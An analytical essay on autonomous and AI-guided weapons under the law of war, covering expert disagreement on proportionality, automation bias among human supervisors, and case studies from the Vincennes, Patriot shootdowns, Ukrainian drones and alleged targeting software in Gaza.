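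A system that established the legally relevant facts correctly in 80 per cent of encounters, and gave the right legal answer in 95 per cent of those, would get both right in 76 per cent of encounters. Perfecting its legal reasoning would raise that to only 80 per cent. On these figures, better sensors and military intelligence would help much more than better legal reasoning.

Written scenarios also help the model by selecting the facts. An author usually mentions a school beside the ammunition store because the school matters. A camera records the school along with several hundred other buildings, and it may not record that the pupils have gone home.

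In an experiment reported in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language models directed simulated defenders against intruding drones and received photographs of some of the approaching objects. One photograph showed a civilian camera drone. A low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, treated the drone as a threat. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified it correctly and advised against intercepting it.

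GPT-6.1 Sol's stated reason was that an interception would risk losing a defender without stopping an intruder. That reason is tactical, and it might not have protected the civilian drone if defenders had been plentiful. These single quotations were chosen to illustrate the models' reasoning, so they don't show how often either model would be right. But they show why a reviewer should test cases in which tactical and legal reasons support different decisions.

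A written question also requires only one answer at one moment. In the earlier example of the tank beside the farmhouse, the right answer changed twenty minutes into the mission, when the enemy withdrew from the river crossing. Testing for such changes would require a scenario that continues after the first decision, with key information arriving late or not at all.

### How far experts agree about proportionality

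People would set a clear standard for machines to meet if they judged proportionality reliably, but the best-known evidence suggests they don't. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and morality of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

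The researchers judged the answers by three criteria: whether experts' answers converged, whether answers changed when relevant facts changed, and whether answers resisted common biases. The academics and officers did well on the second criterion, but the public did not. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, likewise found that their judgments about the proportionality of targeted killings respond to relevant facts. Expertise therefore helps people know which facts matter and, broadly, in which direction those facts should shift a judgment.

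Statman and colleagues found that neither the academics nor the officers agreed to a reasonable degree on where the line is. They conclude that this casts doubt on the protection civilians receive even when armed forces try to respect the rule. In terms of the simple rule above, the experts agree that *h* and *a* matter but hold very different views about *k*.

This finding is limited because two scenarios are a small sample of war, and the participants answered alone, whereas a commander can consult a lawyer and follow guidance from superiors. These procedures might make decisions within one army more uniform, but they could also make the whole army too permissive. The participants were also given the facts, as the language models were. Officers in combat would have to estimate the civilian harm as well as judge it, and might disagree even more.

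Some disagreement may be harmless, because the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, and reasonable commanders can differ. If one officer would accept two civilian deaths and another three, both may be within the law. But the law's protection of civilians becomes unreliable when expert opinions range so widely that almost any decision has some expert's support.

A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character. On this view, being conscientious and taking civilian lives seriously might matter more in a commander than arriving at a particular number. That would favour keeping a person in the role, since it is hard to see how software could have these virtues. But civilians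 near the target may reasonably care more about the number.

### People who supervise machines

Under many proposals, a machine would recommend targets and a person would approve them. The value of this arrangement depends on how well people notice the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to notice them. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, also reduces the arrangement's value if it leads people to reject good advice.

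In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants performed an identification task in a national security setting, some with advice from a human aid and some with advice from an AI. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the aid was also affected by the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the aid as highly competent.

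A short training course that makes operators comfortable with a system, without teaching them how it fails, could leave them more prone to automation bias than complete beginners. A manufacturer's claim that the system is highly accurate might also change how operators use it. But the participants were a representative sample of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Officers with real responsibility might check more carefully, or less carefully because they are tired and under fire.

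The effect on civilians can be large. In an area with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, the recogniser from the earlier example flags an average of 9.5 military and 19.8 civilian vehicles. With no supervisor, or one who approves everything, about 32 per cent of the strikes are on military vehicles. A supervisor who never rejects a real target raises that share to about 83 per cent if she catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, but only to about 37 per cent if she is in a hurry and catches 20 per cent.

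Few published tests show which of these figures is realistic. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that developers test language models in controlled, static settings and don't adequately assess how people work with the models under stress. They want armed forces to test the whole arrangement, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the speed of work. They also cite reports that people in recent wars had very little time for each approval, which would leave even a well-trained supervisor little chance to check anything.

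Official claims tend to be about speed. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon reported that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent during an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that the information was more accurate. Staff could use the time saved to check more buildings, which could help civilians, or to approve more targets.

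A direct experiment wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give trained officers a stream of machine recommendations that included known mistakes, vary the time for each decision and the share of mistakes, and record how many the officers caught. Some officers should also receive evidence from a source other than the machine, because an officer who sees only the image and score the machine produced may be unable to detect its error, however alert she is.

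*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, a legal article, concludes that human oversight remains essential, but that other precautions are possible and sometimes necessary to comply with IHL. For instance, an army could automatically block recommendations of targets near known hospitals, or cap the number of recommendations per hour so that operators have time to examine each one.

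### Certifying a machine when experts disagree

The disagreement over proportionality weakens a common argument against machines, that only human judgment can assure compliance. If two conscientious officers would decide the same case differently, having one of them decide gives civilians little assurance that the decision is lawful. It does give them someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, which is a separate benefit.

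Supporters of learned weapons can't simply cite this disagreement as an argument for machines, because it also removes the agreed answers that engineers would need. Suppose 60 per cent of officers consider an attack proportionate and 40 per cent don't. A machine that classifies it as proportionate matches 60 per cent of their judgments, the highest rate possible for that case. Two officers chosen at random agree only about 52 per cent of the time, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The machine therefore matches officers' judgments more often than they match each other's, even though no one has shown that its answer is right.

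Li and colleagues got round the problem by having three military law experts turn proportionality into a checklist. The five language models they tried as scorers agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average with the checklist, and 71.1 per cent without it. But the checklist may partly reflect the views of the three people who wrote it. Experts in the other experiment disagreed widely, so a different three might have written a checklist that gave a high-scoring model a lower score.

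DARPA's In the Moment programme is for decisions of this type, where experts disagree and there is no right answer to train on. It has concentrated on medical triage, in which a medic with too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first. The aim is to measure the attributes that guide a trusted person's decisions, build an algorithm with similar attributes, and find out whether people are more willing to delegate to it. An army could in theory do the same with a trusted commander's views on proportionality. The algorithm would be consistent and might be predictable, but it would be only as lawful as the commander's judgment. Triage also differs from proportionality because a medic is trying to save everyone and isn't weighing some people's lives against a military gain.

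Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, aims to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. A good measure of difficulty could be more useful than a machine that resolves hard cases. Experts who disagree about a strike that would kill five civilians to destroy a command post may still agree that a strike on a crowded refugee camp with no military target is unlawful, and that a strike on a tank alone in a desert raises no problem of proportionality. Engineers could train and certify a system on clear cases like these, if it reliably stopped and referred all other cases to a person.

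The size of the middle ground would then determine how useful the weapon was. To satisfy every expert, its limit on civilian harm could not exceed the lowest limit any of them gave, which might be zero. Choosing a higher limit would mean siding with some experts against others, and an army would need someone with the authority to make and defend that choice.

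## What weapons already in use show

Autonomous weapons have been in use for more than a century; states were already writing rules for contact mines at sea in 1907. Armed forces operate some today with little controversy, while most states have banned others. Comparing the two groups helps show what makes such a weapon acceptable in practice. The record is much less informative about learned weapons, because in nearly all the well-documented cases engineers wrote the targeting rules by hand.

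### Guns that defend ships and tanks

A close-in gun is a warship's last defence against missiles. In a typical design, a radar searches the area around the ship, and a computer works out each object's speed and course from successive echoes. If an object is approaching fast on a path that would bring it close to the ship, the gun fires a stream of shells at it and keeps correcting its aim. This can all happen within seconds. Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks. Small radars on the vehicle detect an incoming rocket, and a computer calculates whether it will hit. If so, a launcher fires fragments or a small projectile to destroy it before it reaches the armour.

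According to the ICRC, armed forces usually use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and other objects that are military by nature. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

A close-in gun seems to be lawful mainly because of these limits, not its engineering. If an army set up the same gun beside a busy city airport and switched it to automatic, the radar, program and shells would be unchanged, but civilian aircraft would approach all day and shells that missed would fall on houses. Few commanders could defend that as reasonable. If a badly built gun on a ship far from any civilian traffic missed half the incoming missiles, the crew would be in danger, but there would be little to object to under IHL. Engineering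 supports the limits, for instance by measuring speed accurately enough to exclude slower civilian aircraft.

Active protection systems are a harder case, because tanks drive through towns, where the weapon's surroundings may no longer be limited. Live supervision is also weaker, because a rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. The crew can switch the system off before entering a crowded street but can't veto a particular shot. The target profile is still very narrow, since hardly any civilian object flies straight at a tank at that speed. Fragments may injure people nearby, so proportionality still has to be assessed. This example suggests that a strict limit on what can trigger a weapon may partly make up for looser limits elsewhere, but a weapon that searches a town for army trucks would lack both a narrow target profile and limited surroundings.

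The good reputation of these systems is therefore weak evidence for using autonomy more widely. The ICRC cautions that even the current limits don't resolve every concern. It also warns that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous systems less reliable in war than in peacetime, and reports that militaries are increasingly interested in using them against more types of target and in more situations.

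### Why understanding a landmine was not enough

An anti-personnel mine is about as transparent as a weapon can be. It explodes when something presses on it hard enough. A soldier who lays one knows its target profile exactly and can predict what it will do when someone steps on it, but not who that person will be.

The longer a mine stays active, the more likely it is to harm a civilian. Suppose a civilian has a one in 1,000 chance of stepping on a particular mine on any given day. Over a week, the chance is about 0.7 per cent. If the mine stays active for ten years and nothing else sets it off, the chance is about 97 per cent. The risk rises even though the mechanism stays the same and works exactly as an engineer would predict.

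States first tried to deal with this through limits. In 1907 they agreed that certain contact mines at sea must become harmless once their users lost control of them. The first protocol on landmines followed in 1980, and a stricter version in 1996 required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could stay active. A year later, according to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states decided that these limits were still not enough for mines designed to be triggered by a person, and banned those mines. Their treaty doesn't ban anti-vehicle mines.

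The ICRC wants states to draw on this history and prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons before they spread. The mine ban is good evidence that a predictable mechanism doesn't make a weapon acceptable. It is weaker evidence about what existing law requires, because states banned the mines through a new treaty that binds only those that join. The ICRC acknowledges that some military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do.

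Defenders of learned weapons can also argue that a drone's battery may run out within an hour, and that its recogniser can at least try to distinguish a soldier from a child. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions partly supports this argument. It exempts a weapon from its ban if, among other conditions, the weapon has fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object and able to destroy or deactivate itself electronically. States therefore accepted engineering as a reason to permit a weapon, but they also limited the number of submunitions.

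Mines also show how easily limits on a weapon's use fail in practice. A minefield may go unfenced because the soldiers who should build the fence have retreated. The ICRC says that armies used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable consequences for civilians. If a learned weapon is lawful only in an empty desert, its lawfulness likewise depends on commanders keeping it there when the fighting moves into a town.

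### How a crew misread accurate data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and combines the data on its displays.

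*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the official inquiry, includes an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. The airliner was climbing, but a member of the ship's crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others on watch believed the same. The first such report came 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. The investigators could not reconcile it with the recorded data.

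The crew had also labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code, and an operator had read a code that Iranian F-14s used. The airliner wasn't sending that code. The operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield and may have received a reply from another aircraft on the ground or nearby. The equipment didn't keep the query aimed at the target as it moved, so somebody had to remember to re-aim it by hand.

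Misreading the altitude and leaving the query in the wrong place were human errors, but the design made both easier. Crowe recommended that engineers look into displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Ding (2024), a scholarly article on military accidents, traces this shootdown and others partly to software decisions made long before the battle. It argues that armed forces often leave software to contractors and give its eventual users little say.

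The Vincennes case supports automation only for position and altitude, which the machine got right and the people got wrong. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft, which remained "a matter for human judgment", so the case can't show that a machine would have recognised an airliner. It does suggest a smaller role for engineering, since a simple warning that the altitude reports contradicted the radar might have made the captain hesitate. Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive, given how little time the captain had.

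The first official account was wrong too. Crowe initially said the airliner was diving outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty found it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe and the defence secretary said the mistakes were not due to negligence, and the Navy disciplined nobody, according to the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

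### What went wrong with the Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies each object by flight path and other characteristics. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode the Patriot is an autonomous weapon, but not a learned one.

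During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

The British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second kind of transponder query, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system,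 and didn't focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The transponder malfunctioned, but the computer applied its classification criteria as written. Its programmers had made them very broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The error was in the target profile, which anyone with access to the program could have read. This shows that a transparent rule can still match objects its designers never meant to attack.

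US Central Command, by contrast, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The two explanations are compatible, but the American argument that mere malfunctions don't violate the law of war applies easily to the transponder and much less well to the criteria and the training, because people chose both of those.

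#### Two accounts of the second shootdown

On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The matching reports made the operators more confident in the identification, and the command centre ordered a launch.

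In Hawley's account, nobody at the command centre intended to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker detected the F/A-18.

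For a lawyer, the most important difference between these accounts is whether people acted on a mistaken belief, as Central Command says, or an officer activated an autonomous weapon without realising it, as Hawley says. In the first case, a court could ask whether the belief was reasonable. The public record doesn't show which account is right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns, and the board's full report is classified.

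The safeguard failed in both versions. Two batteries that have the same software or suffer the same interference can make the same error, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. The standby order also gave people a veto that at least one of them apparently didn't understand.

#### A low error rate and many wrong strikes

The Patriot is one of the few weapons with real figures for both wrong strikes and the air traffic around it. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft.

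Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even that low error rate produced a large share of wrong strikes, as in the earlier example of tanks among civilian trucks. A tester who looked only at errors per aircraft might have called the rate excellent.

Hawley reports that a series of earlier operational tests had also shown that the automated engagement logic was prone to misclassification. Developers never fully fixed the problem in later software, and crew training didn't cover it. This weakens any argument that testing is enough by itself, because a test improves a commander's forecast only if someone tells the commander the result.

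Both the Board and Hawley's team recommended giving operators more control, and the Army changed its procedures and parts of its training. The quickest remedy was to limit the Patriot's use. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot batteries engage on their own authority, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley thinks the rule largely removed the Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to engage it.

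He is also sceptical about live supervision. People are poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, and he writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The official requirement for human control has sometimes meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". If he is right, supervision is probably the least dependable of the limits on how armed forces use defensive weapons, at least when decisions take seconds.

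The Patriot shootdowns are evidence of how automated classification fails. They don't show that the system's users broke the rule of distinction, because that rule protects civilians, not friendly military aircraft. But an airliner could also match an over-broad profile and be shot down.

### Drones that guide themselves in the last stretch

Learned models are used in combat on a large scale in Ukraine, mostly to deal with jamming. A pilot steers a drone by radio and video. Near the target, where jamming may cut the link, software takes over and steers towards the object in the picture. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes how machine vision is used in the last several hundred metres. Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone can strike by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield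 AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

These drones generally aren't autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them, because a person picks the target and the software only follows it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and engage targets on their own. The pilot's judgment also has little time to go out of date. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A bus could still drive in front of the target in that time, but a unit is less likely to surrender or leave than during an hour-long search.

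Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI on its long-range drones analyses live video in the final phase to identify military equipment, according to *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The drones are learned weapons if the software picks whichever vehicle it recognises on arrival, but not if it only confirms an object that an analyst has already chosen from a satellite picture, because then a person has selected the target. The ministry's description could fit either arrangement, so Ukraine may have fielded a learned weapon, but the description doesn't establish that.

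#### Hit rates and error rates

The best-known performance figure, from the CSIS research, is that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones (reported in Breaking Defense, 2025). This is impressive if it holds generally, and it explains why Ukraine wanted such guidance on about half the drones it bought in 2025. But a lawyer can't tell from a hit rate what happened to the drones that missed.

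Suppose that 20 of 100 ordinary drones hit their targets and the other 80 crash in fields. Of 100 guided drones, 70 hit their targets, 27 crash in fields, and 3 switch to a civilian car beside the target. The hit rate more than triples, but the number of civilian cars struck also rises from zero to three. These numbers are invented, and real guidance might well reduce civilian harm by keeping drones from flying off course. The published ratio is consistent with either an increase or a decrease in civilian harm.

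A pilot in a Ukrainian mechanised brigade told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Later reports are more favourable. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use on small short-range drones to 2025 and on medium-range drones to 2026, and credits the technology with largely overcoming jamming. This helps drones reach their targets but doesn't show whether they choose the right ones.

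Interceptor drones are the closest Ukrainian parallel to close-in guns. Varenikova (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that they had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. The setting favours automation because an attack drone in flight is a military objective by nature and has nobody on board. The record is too short to establish a low error rate. Even 50 independent strikes that all hit the right object would only support the claim that the error rate is below about 5.8 per cent.

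### When people approve a machine's targets

Two recent wars have produced claims about how carefully people check the targets that software suggests. The ICRC treats such software as an aid to human decisions, not as an autonomous weapon.

The most detailed claims concern Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used in Gaza from October 2023. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the allegations in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post on the law-of-war blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, summarises them. Lavender reportedly marked tens of thousands of people as potential targets, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. Operators reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and the rules reportedly allowed up to 20 civilian deaths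 for a low-ranking Hamas member. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the allegations are true, approval offered little protection. At 20 seconds each, one operator could approve 1,800 people as targets in ten hours, and at the reported error rate about 180 of those approvals would be wrong. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice an obvious mismatch in a file, but hardly enough to question the intelligence behind it, even for someone without the automation bias found in experiments. The allegations remain disputed, and the 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error and who checked. The figure also doesn't distinguish civilian deaths caused by misidentification from those that resulted from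 how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. Better software could reduce deaths from misidentification without affecting the deaths commanders were willing to accept.

The Lieber Institute post uses Gaza to question the American position in the Geneva talks. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The post argues that oversight under such a flexible standard can become nominal when machines produce more targets than people can examine. The warning is sound, but it also applies to stricter wording. A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would permit 20-second approvals unless it also required time and independent information.

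Much less is public about the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon was using AI-powered weapons in the war, as well as tools such as Anthropic's Claude, a language model. That statement doesn't establish whether software chose any target or caused any wrongful strike, or how long officers had to check its output. A language model can summarise intelligence or suggest priorities without controlling a weapon.

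In its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted additional restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models, according to the Lieber Institute post. This indicates which options the Pentagon wanted to keep open, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon used a language model to run an autonomous weapon in Iran.

### Why wrongful attacks go uncounted

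Public data on wrongful attacks by learned weapons are scarce. None of the figures from Ukraine, Gaza or Iran gives both numbers needed to calculate an error rate: how many strikes were made by weapons that selected their own targets with a trained model, and how many of those strikes hit civilians.

Even large casualty counts are little help in judging autonomous weapons. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a United Nations report cited by Mother Jones. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the total doesn't separate the casualties they caused from those caused by drones that a person steered all the way. It also doesn't separate mistakes from deliberate attacks on civilians.

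In each of the best-documented cases, a government had strong reasons to investigate and access to recorded data. The Tornado's crew were British, the F/A-18's pilot was American, and Flight 655 was an airliner whose loss became an international crisis. An attack on a family in a truck near a front line may never be investigated, and the impact usually destroys the drone that carried the evidence. Known cases therefore probably understate the errors that harm civilians, though nobody can say by how much.

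Armed forces could provide better evidence without revealing how their recognisers work. For each type of weapon and terrain, they could publish how many times they activated the weapon, how many strikes it made, and how many of those hit something other than a lawful target. Independent investigators would need access to some recordings of the strikes, because a unit that never checks what it hit will report no mistakes even if it made some.
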